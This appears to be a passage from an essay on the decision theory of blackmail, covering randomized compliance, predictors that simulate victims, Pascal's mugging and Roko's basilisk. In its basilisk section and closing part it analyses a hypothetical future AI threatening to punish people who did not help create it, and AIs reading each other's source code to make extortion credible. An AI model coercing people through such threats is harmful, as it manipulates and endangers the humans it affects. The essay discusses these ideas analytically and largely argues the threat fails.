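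With blackmail, the alternative to a threat is usually that nothing happens, so the victim has to keep the threatener's average gain below zero. He does this if his probability of paying, x, is below the confidence that the threatener needs before a threat is worth making:

x < k/(g + k).

In Mechanical Blackmail, the limit is just over 99.9%. If the victim pays just under 99.9% of the time and a blackmailer threatens him anyway, on average he loses about $1,000 from paying and another $1,000 from his rare refusals.

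| Threat | Pay less often than | Average loss per threat at that rate | Loss if he always pays | Loss if he never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | about $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | 60% | $120 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Alice and Bob | 33.3% | $7,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Bob saves much less than the victim in Mechanical Blackmail, because Alice loses only $500 by pressing the button. If punishing him cost her nothing, any chance of payment would make her threat profitable, and he could remove her incentive only by never paying. No probability of complying, even zero, can deter a prosecutor who benefits from making an example of someone.

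Paying some of the time, instead of never, greatly reduces the damage that indiscriminate threateners do. Suppose the selective blackmailers in Mechanical Blackmail know exactly how likely the victim is to pay, and threaten him only if it is profitable. If he pays just under 99.9% of the time, only the indiscriminate blackmailers threaten him, and he loses about $2,000 on average to each. He then does better than if he always paid, as long as fewer than about half of all blackmailers are indiscriminate. If he always refused, that limit would be one in a thousand. Paying some of the time also raises the limit from two thirds to five sixths in Counterfactual Blackmail, and from one in ten to one in seven for Bob.

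This policy also deals with both problems of selective refusal. The victim responds to everyone in the same way, so a blackmailer gains nothing by pretending to be a poor predictor, and one who commits to ignoring her forecast loses a little on average with every letter. But the victim needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose, and the threatener has an incentive to exaggerate her losses. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail would really lose only $500,000 from publication, she makes an average profit of about $500 per letter from a victim who pays 99.9% of the time. When the victim knows nothing about the threatener's stakes, the proposal is to refuse outright.

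The victim also has to distinguish threats from other dangers. A driver should always swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because nobody dropped it to get something from him. A company can try to make its threat look like that kind of danger by sending employees who have no authority to change its terms. The victim should then treat the company and its employees as a single threatener.

He also has to go through with the refusals. About once in a thousand letters, the random draw will require him to refuse, losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000. An agent that follows CDT would pay anyway unless it had bound itself beforehand.

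### What the predictor has to read

A victim who pays 99.9% of the time doesn't deter a blackmailer whose predictor reports only his most likely action. The predictor forecasts that he will pay, so she sends the letter, and he loses about $2,000 on average, when always paying would have cost him $1,000. She makes no profit either, but she can't tell that from the forecast. To get a forecast of refusal, he would have to refuse more than half the time, and each indiscriminate threat would then cost him over $500,000 on average.

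Running a copy of the victim a few times doesn't help the blackmailer much. Three runs would all end in payment 99.7% of the time, and the blackmailer would need nearly 700 for an even chance of seeing at least one refusal. For the same reason, Neal's player can occasionally take both boxes against a predictor that goes by the majority of three simulations.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish two kinds of simulation. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the exact action a player will take, including the result of any random choice, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probabilities. They illustrate this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. An opponent who knows the robot's next move wins every time, but knowing that each move has a probability of one third is no help.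 If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots that each always play one fixed move, both kinds of simulation reveal the move.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the outcome depends on which kind of simulation the blackmailer uses. With mixed-strategy simulation, she sees that the victim's probability of paying is slightly too low and sends no letter. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns whether he will pay this time, and she sends a letter only on the 99.9% of occasions when he will. He loses $999 on average, although always refusing would have cost him nothing.

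Complying at random doesn't help against pure-strategy simulation, even when some threateners are indiscriminate. The victim's average loss is then x × c + m × (1 − x) × h, which rises or falls steadily as x increases, so the victim does best by either always complying or never complying. The threshold between the two is again r = 1/m.

Each victim also has to make the random choice individually, like the robot that chooses its own moves. If 99.9% of people always pay and 0.1% always refuse, the overall payment rate is the same as if each person paid with 99.9% probability, but a threatener can use either kind of simulation to pick out the payers.

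A blackmailer may be able to predict a program's random choices. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a puzzle in which Death predicts perfectly which of two cities a person will be in and waits there. Choosing with pseudorandom numbers doesn't help, because they come from a fixed calculation that Death can do too. A truly random coin would give the person a 50% chance of survival. Similarly, a blackmailer who copies a program and the starting value for its pseudorandom numbers can work out whether it will pay. The program needs a source of randomness that she can't copy or predict.

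Even then, she has to look, and she may choose not to. Kovařík and colleagues show why with a game in which Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it cheats, she loses the $100,000. For $2,000 she can learn its probability of cooperating. Once she has paid, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, so Bob has no reason to make his more likely to cooperate than that. But trusting such a robot gains her nothing on average, so she can't recover the $2,000. In the only equilibrium, she neither pays for the information nor lends the money.

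The blackmailer also gains nothing by simulating a victim who pays as often as he safely can. He benefits if she responds by sending no letter. But a proof by Kovařík and colleagues implies that always paying, with her sending the letter without checking, is still an equilibrium when she can simulate him this way. If he alone switched to paying 99.9% of the time, she would still send the letter, and his average loss would double.

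He could try to get her to simulate him by publishing his source code or paying for the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that a subsidy would work well in practice, because the person doing the analysis would be tempted to save effort and keep some of the money. A careless analysis might still distinguish someone who always pays from someone who never does, but it could easily miss a refusal rate of one in a thousand.

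## Very large punishments and weak predictors

A blackmailer who predicts poorly might compensate by threatening a worse punishment. The accuracy needed to justify refusing approaches 1 as r grows, so even if she only rarely threatens people who would refuse, a large enough punishment makes paying the better policy.

When the threatener punishes predicted resisters, the accuracy needed to justify complying falls towards one half as the punishment grows. A predictor who is right only 50.01% of the time can make complying worthwhile if the punishment is more than 5,000 times as bad as complying. A threatener who can name any punishment would therefore need hardly any skill at prediction if the victim believed a threat of enormous punishment as firmly as a threat of modest punishment.

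### Threats that become less believable as they grow

If the threatener carries out the punishment only with probability q, q × r replaces r in both conditions for complying, as before. The values it has to exceed, (1 − b)/a and 1/(1 − a − b), don't depend on the size of the punishment, so the effect of a larger punishment depends on how q × r changes as r grows.

If q falls more slowly than 1/r, q × r grows without limit, so a large enough punishment can make up for any weak forecast. If q falls in proportion to 1/r, q × r levels off. If q falls faster than 1/r, q × r eventually shrinks towards zero, and a larger punishment then gives the victim less reason to comply. The table shows q × r for one example of each case. In all three examples, the victim starts to have serious doubts when r is around 100.

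| Punishment ratio (r) | q = 1/√(1 + r/100) | q = 1/(1 + r/100) | q = 1/(1 + (r/100)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 71 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 995 | 99 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

In the middle example, q × r never goes above 100, so the better policy is to refuse a blackmailer who predicts correctly more than about 99% of the time, whatever she threatens. Nobody should comply with a punisher of predicted resisters who predicts correctly less than 50.5% of the time. In the last example, the most effective punishment is 100 times as bad as complying. If the threatener makes it 10,000 times as bad, q × r is just below 1, and people have no reason to comply with a punisher of predicted resisters, even if her predictions are perfect.

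### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) gives the best-known argument that q falls too slowly. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again.

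The number takes only a few symbols to write, though. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Adding an arrow to the number lengthens the mugger's hypothesis by only a few bits but increases the threatened harm enormously, so q falls far more slowly than 1/r. Yudkowsky was sure that he shouldn't pay but couldn't satisfactorily explain why, and he worried that an AI that followed the calculation literally would pay.

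This mugger makes no forecast, so Ellsberg's condition for an ordinary threat applies, and the victim should pay if q × r is above 1. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaced the threat with a promise. In it, Blaise Pascal says there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger would keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one such day. Pascal can expect to gain about 99 days, so he hands over the wallet. The mugger has heard that Pascal always maximises expected utility, so he has a forecast of sorts, and he might not have approached someone known for refusing such offers.

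Pascal's mistake may have been to state his probability before he heard the promise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to going first in a game where two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Baumann also notes that Pascal reasoned better earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of returning 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning 20,000.

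The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so the probability that he can deliver needn't fall as the amount rises. This is a fair point about his ability, but he must also be willing to carry out the threat, and his willingness may well depend on the size of the punishment.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days at 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000), so no single promise is worth even a millionth of a day to him. He also guesses that there is a 1/2^x chance of the mugger promising x days. The mugger replies that for any promise of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. The number of colleagues offsets the low probability of each promise, so every large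 value of x adds about a millionth of a day to Pascal's expected gain, and the total is infinite. It stays infinite when he multiplies it by the tiny probability that the colleagues exist.

Pascal can justify refusing if the probability he assigns falls exponentially as the stakes grow, but he admits that his only reason for assigning it this way is to keep his wallet. A probability that falls in proportion to 1/r protects a victim from one threat of a stated size, but maybe not from an unlimited supply of possible threateners. She needs a better reason than not wanting to comply if her probability is to fall faster than that.

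The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that it would also be inconsistent to lower one's probability faster than the stakes rise. Someone who does this might refuse a single demand for $20 but accept 2,000 demands for a penny, each with a proportionally smaller promise. This is a problem only if he judges each demand separately, because with one policy for the whole series he can refuse the pennies too.

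### What a larger punishment costs the threatener

The threatener's own costs are an independent reason for q to fall. Suppose Alice can threaten any amount of harm, and each dollar of harm she inflicts costs her five cents, as when she presses her button. She demands $1,000, her forecasts are right 80% of the time, and half of all people would pay. Paying is the better policy if r is above 4. But at r = 80, carrying out the threat costs her $4,000, and because one in five of the people she threatens refuses, she only breaks even. If 90% of people would pay, she breaks even at r = 720.

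If everyone obeys a threat, the threatener never has to carry it out, so the harm she would suffer by punishing doesn't by itself limit the size of a threat that is certain to work. However, a victim who knows that the punishment would ruin the threatener has good reason to doubt that she would punish a refusal, unless she has bound herself to do it.

Even if everybody complies, an imperfect predictor who punishes the people she expects to resist bears the cost of punishing some compliers by mistake. If she is right 51% of the time, she punishes 49% of compliers. If each complier gives her $1,000, she profits only if a punishment costs her less than about $2,040, but complying is worthwhile only if a punishment costs the victim more than $50,000. If a punishment costs both sides the same and she gains exactly what compliers give up, she must be right more than two thirds of the time to profit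 from making people comply, whatever punishment she chooses. A weak predictor can therefore rely on huge punishments only if they cost her very little to inflict.

### Rival threateners

Another threatener might punish people for doing what the first one demands. Suppose that the first exists with probability f and the rival with probability g, and that they threaten the same punishment and predict equally well. Complying with the first is then better only if

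(f − g) × r × (1 − a − b) > 1.

If the two threateners are equally likely, you lose c by complying and don't reduce the expected punishment. Yudkowsky thinks this defeats Pascal's original wager, that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. For every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who punishes it, and it is easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel out. Finite stakes cancel only if they balance exactly. If r is a million and both threateners are right 90% of the time, complying is worthwhile if the first threatener's probability exceeds the rival's by more than 1 in 800,000.

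One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing the mugger should make the deaths more likely. Another answered that the mugger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. A third didn't think this applied to someone who opens with an outrageous claim to get money. But with stakes this large, even a small tendency to tell the truth would be enough to favor paying.

Hiller and Hasan nevertheless base their own solution on rival rewards. They argue that Pascal can disregard a tiny chance of a vast reward the mugger has mentioned if he might get many similar rewards, which nobody has mentioned, by refusing. This requires symmetry between the mentioned and unmentioned rewards, and the mugger's actual offer may upset it. The reply is stronger against a threat that nobody has made, because no message favours one imagined threatener over another.

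### Limits on what the victim can lose

A victim whose utility is bounded has a worst possible loss, so no threatener can raise h beyond it. The threatener can still raise r by asking for less, but the bound limits how much she can demand. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, the victim should comply only if doing so would lose them less than 2% of the worst possible loss. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues against a bound because an agent that had reached its upper limit would have no reason to do anything more. Whoever built the agent would also have to guess the limit. If it were too high, a mugger could still exploit the agent, and if it were too low, the agent would stop when it could still do more good.

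*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that a random person's claims probably have little connection with states of the world in which very many people suffer. Few people can ever decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so the chance of being one of them might be about one in 20 quadrillion. The probability then falls in proportion to 1/r. The essay objects that the same reasoning would make us absurdly pessimistic about affecting the climate, since that would affect everyone who lives in the coming centuries. The suggestion also doesn't protect a victim who is herself threatened with an enormous punishment, because only one person's fate is at stake.

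Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would stop the mugger, but the essay shows that it leads to disastrous choices in other cases. Someone who treats a one in 20 chance as zero would accept a penny for a one in 20 risk of losing everything he owns. A victim who treats a blackmailer's small error rate as zero makes the same mistake, because she would refuse to comply however large the punishment was.

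### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on Less Wrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. It concerned a future superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's considered values. Such an AI could do more good the earlier it existed, so Roko suggested that it might commit to punishing people who had known about the risks to human survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw this would then have a reason to give. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a glance, because only people who had thought about such an AI seemed to be at risk.

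*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. When a commenter said that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Other users promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, and outsiders took this to mean the community believed the argument. He later said that he had never thought Roko was right about this kind of AI, but had been angry that someone who believed an idea was dangerous would publish it.

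In the basilisk case, an AI punishes predicted resisters, but it infers what people did in the past instead of forecasting what they will do. It sends no demand, and it might mistakenly punish someone who helped. Helping could causally lower the risk of punishment by leaving a record for the AI to find, so even a CDT agent would help if r were large enough and it believed the threat.

Suppose the punishment is a million times as bad as giving up the money, and the AI correctly identifies 90% of helpers and 90% of people who didn't help. Helping is better if the probability that such an AI will exist and carry out the punishment is above one in 800,000. If the AI never misjudged anyone, the threshold would be one in a million. Its accuracy therefore matters very little, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether it would punish anyone.

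Some of the replies to Pascal's mugging also apply here. Nobody has received a message from the AI, so there is less reason than with the mugger to favour one imagined threatener over its rivals. An AI is perhaps more likely to want help with its creation than to punish people for helping, but each possible AI would want people to help it and not its competitors. Hanson's suggestion doesn't apply, because the punishment falls on the person making the choice. The effort of punishing someone may not be much reason to doubt the threat either, if a superintelligent AI could inflict a terrible punishment easily.

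### The person's model of the AI

Once the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing those who didn't uses up resources without changing that. An AI that followed CDT would therefore not punish them. One that followed something like FDT might, but only if people in the past had modelled its decision well enough for their behaviour to depend on it. The basilisk threat therefore works only if the AI and the person each model the other accurately.

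Suppose 30% of those who hear the argument would help out of fear if the future AI would punish. If their idea of the AI is too vague to distinguish one that would punish from one that wouldn't, 30% would also help a merciful AI. The AI then gets the same help either way, so it gains nothing by deciding to punish.

If people could distinguish slightly between a punishing AI and a merciful one, so that 30% would help the first and 29% the second, deciding to punish would gain the AI the help of one more person in a hundred. This gap corresponds to 1 − a − b with the roles reversed. Punishing is worthwhile for the AI if the gap multiplied by the value of one person's help exceeds what the AI loses per person, on average, by punishing.

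A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for people distressed by such ideas, asked why it wouldn't be enough for torture to raise the chance of cooperation slightly. If the AI cared enormously about being created, a tiny increase could be enough, just as a huge punishment can make up for a weak predictor. But there has to be some increase. People's present ideas about future AIs come from stories and from one another's arguments, and would probably be much the same whichever AI was eventually built. If the threat drives more people to join Roko's mob than to help, it lowers the chance of cooperation. These points don't prove that the effect is exactly zero, but they give the AI little reason to think that punishing would be worthwhile.

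The post says that a human vaguely imagining a future AI isn't modelling it, and guesses that a reliable model would take a brain at least the size of a planet. It also reprints a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can tell, nobody on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be. He says a blackmailing AI would most like people to believe in the punishment, and then not carry it out. In his view, punishing would be worthwhile only if the victim could detect that bluff, and he sees no reason why anyone would work that hard to help a blackmailer.

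### Agents that can model each other

These obstacles are much smaller between two AI systems that can read each other's source code. Yudkowsky accepts that two such agents might know each other well enough to cooperate with confidence if both wanted to. A blackmail victim doesn't want to cooperate, but she might still learn enough about the blackmailer to make the threat credible. For example, an AI that studied another in order to trade with it would also find out whether the other AI carries out its threats.

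The models might not need to be full simulations. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, argues that short proofs about how the other side would behave take much less computing power. But a proof still has to start from accurate knowledge of how the other agent decides. Critch also expects such dealings to involve many civilisations with shared norms, some of which might refuse certain kinds of trade.

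Another commenter on the post agrees that this kind of extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs. But the commenter is quite worried about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because the reassuring argument will no longer apply. The commenter also doubts that we will solve the philosophical problems involved soon without a superintelligence's help.

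Even if both agents had perfect models of each other, that wouldn't determine which one gives in, because each would like the other to treat its commitment as fixed.
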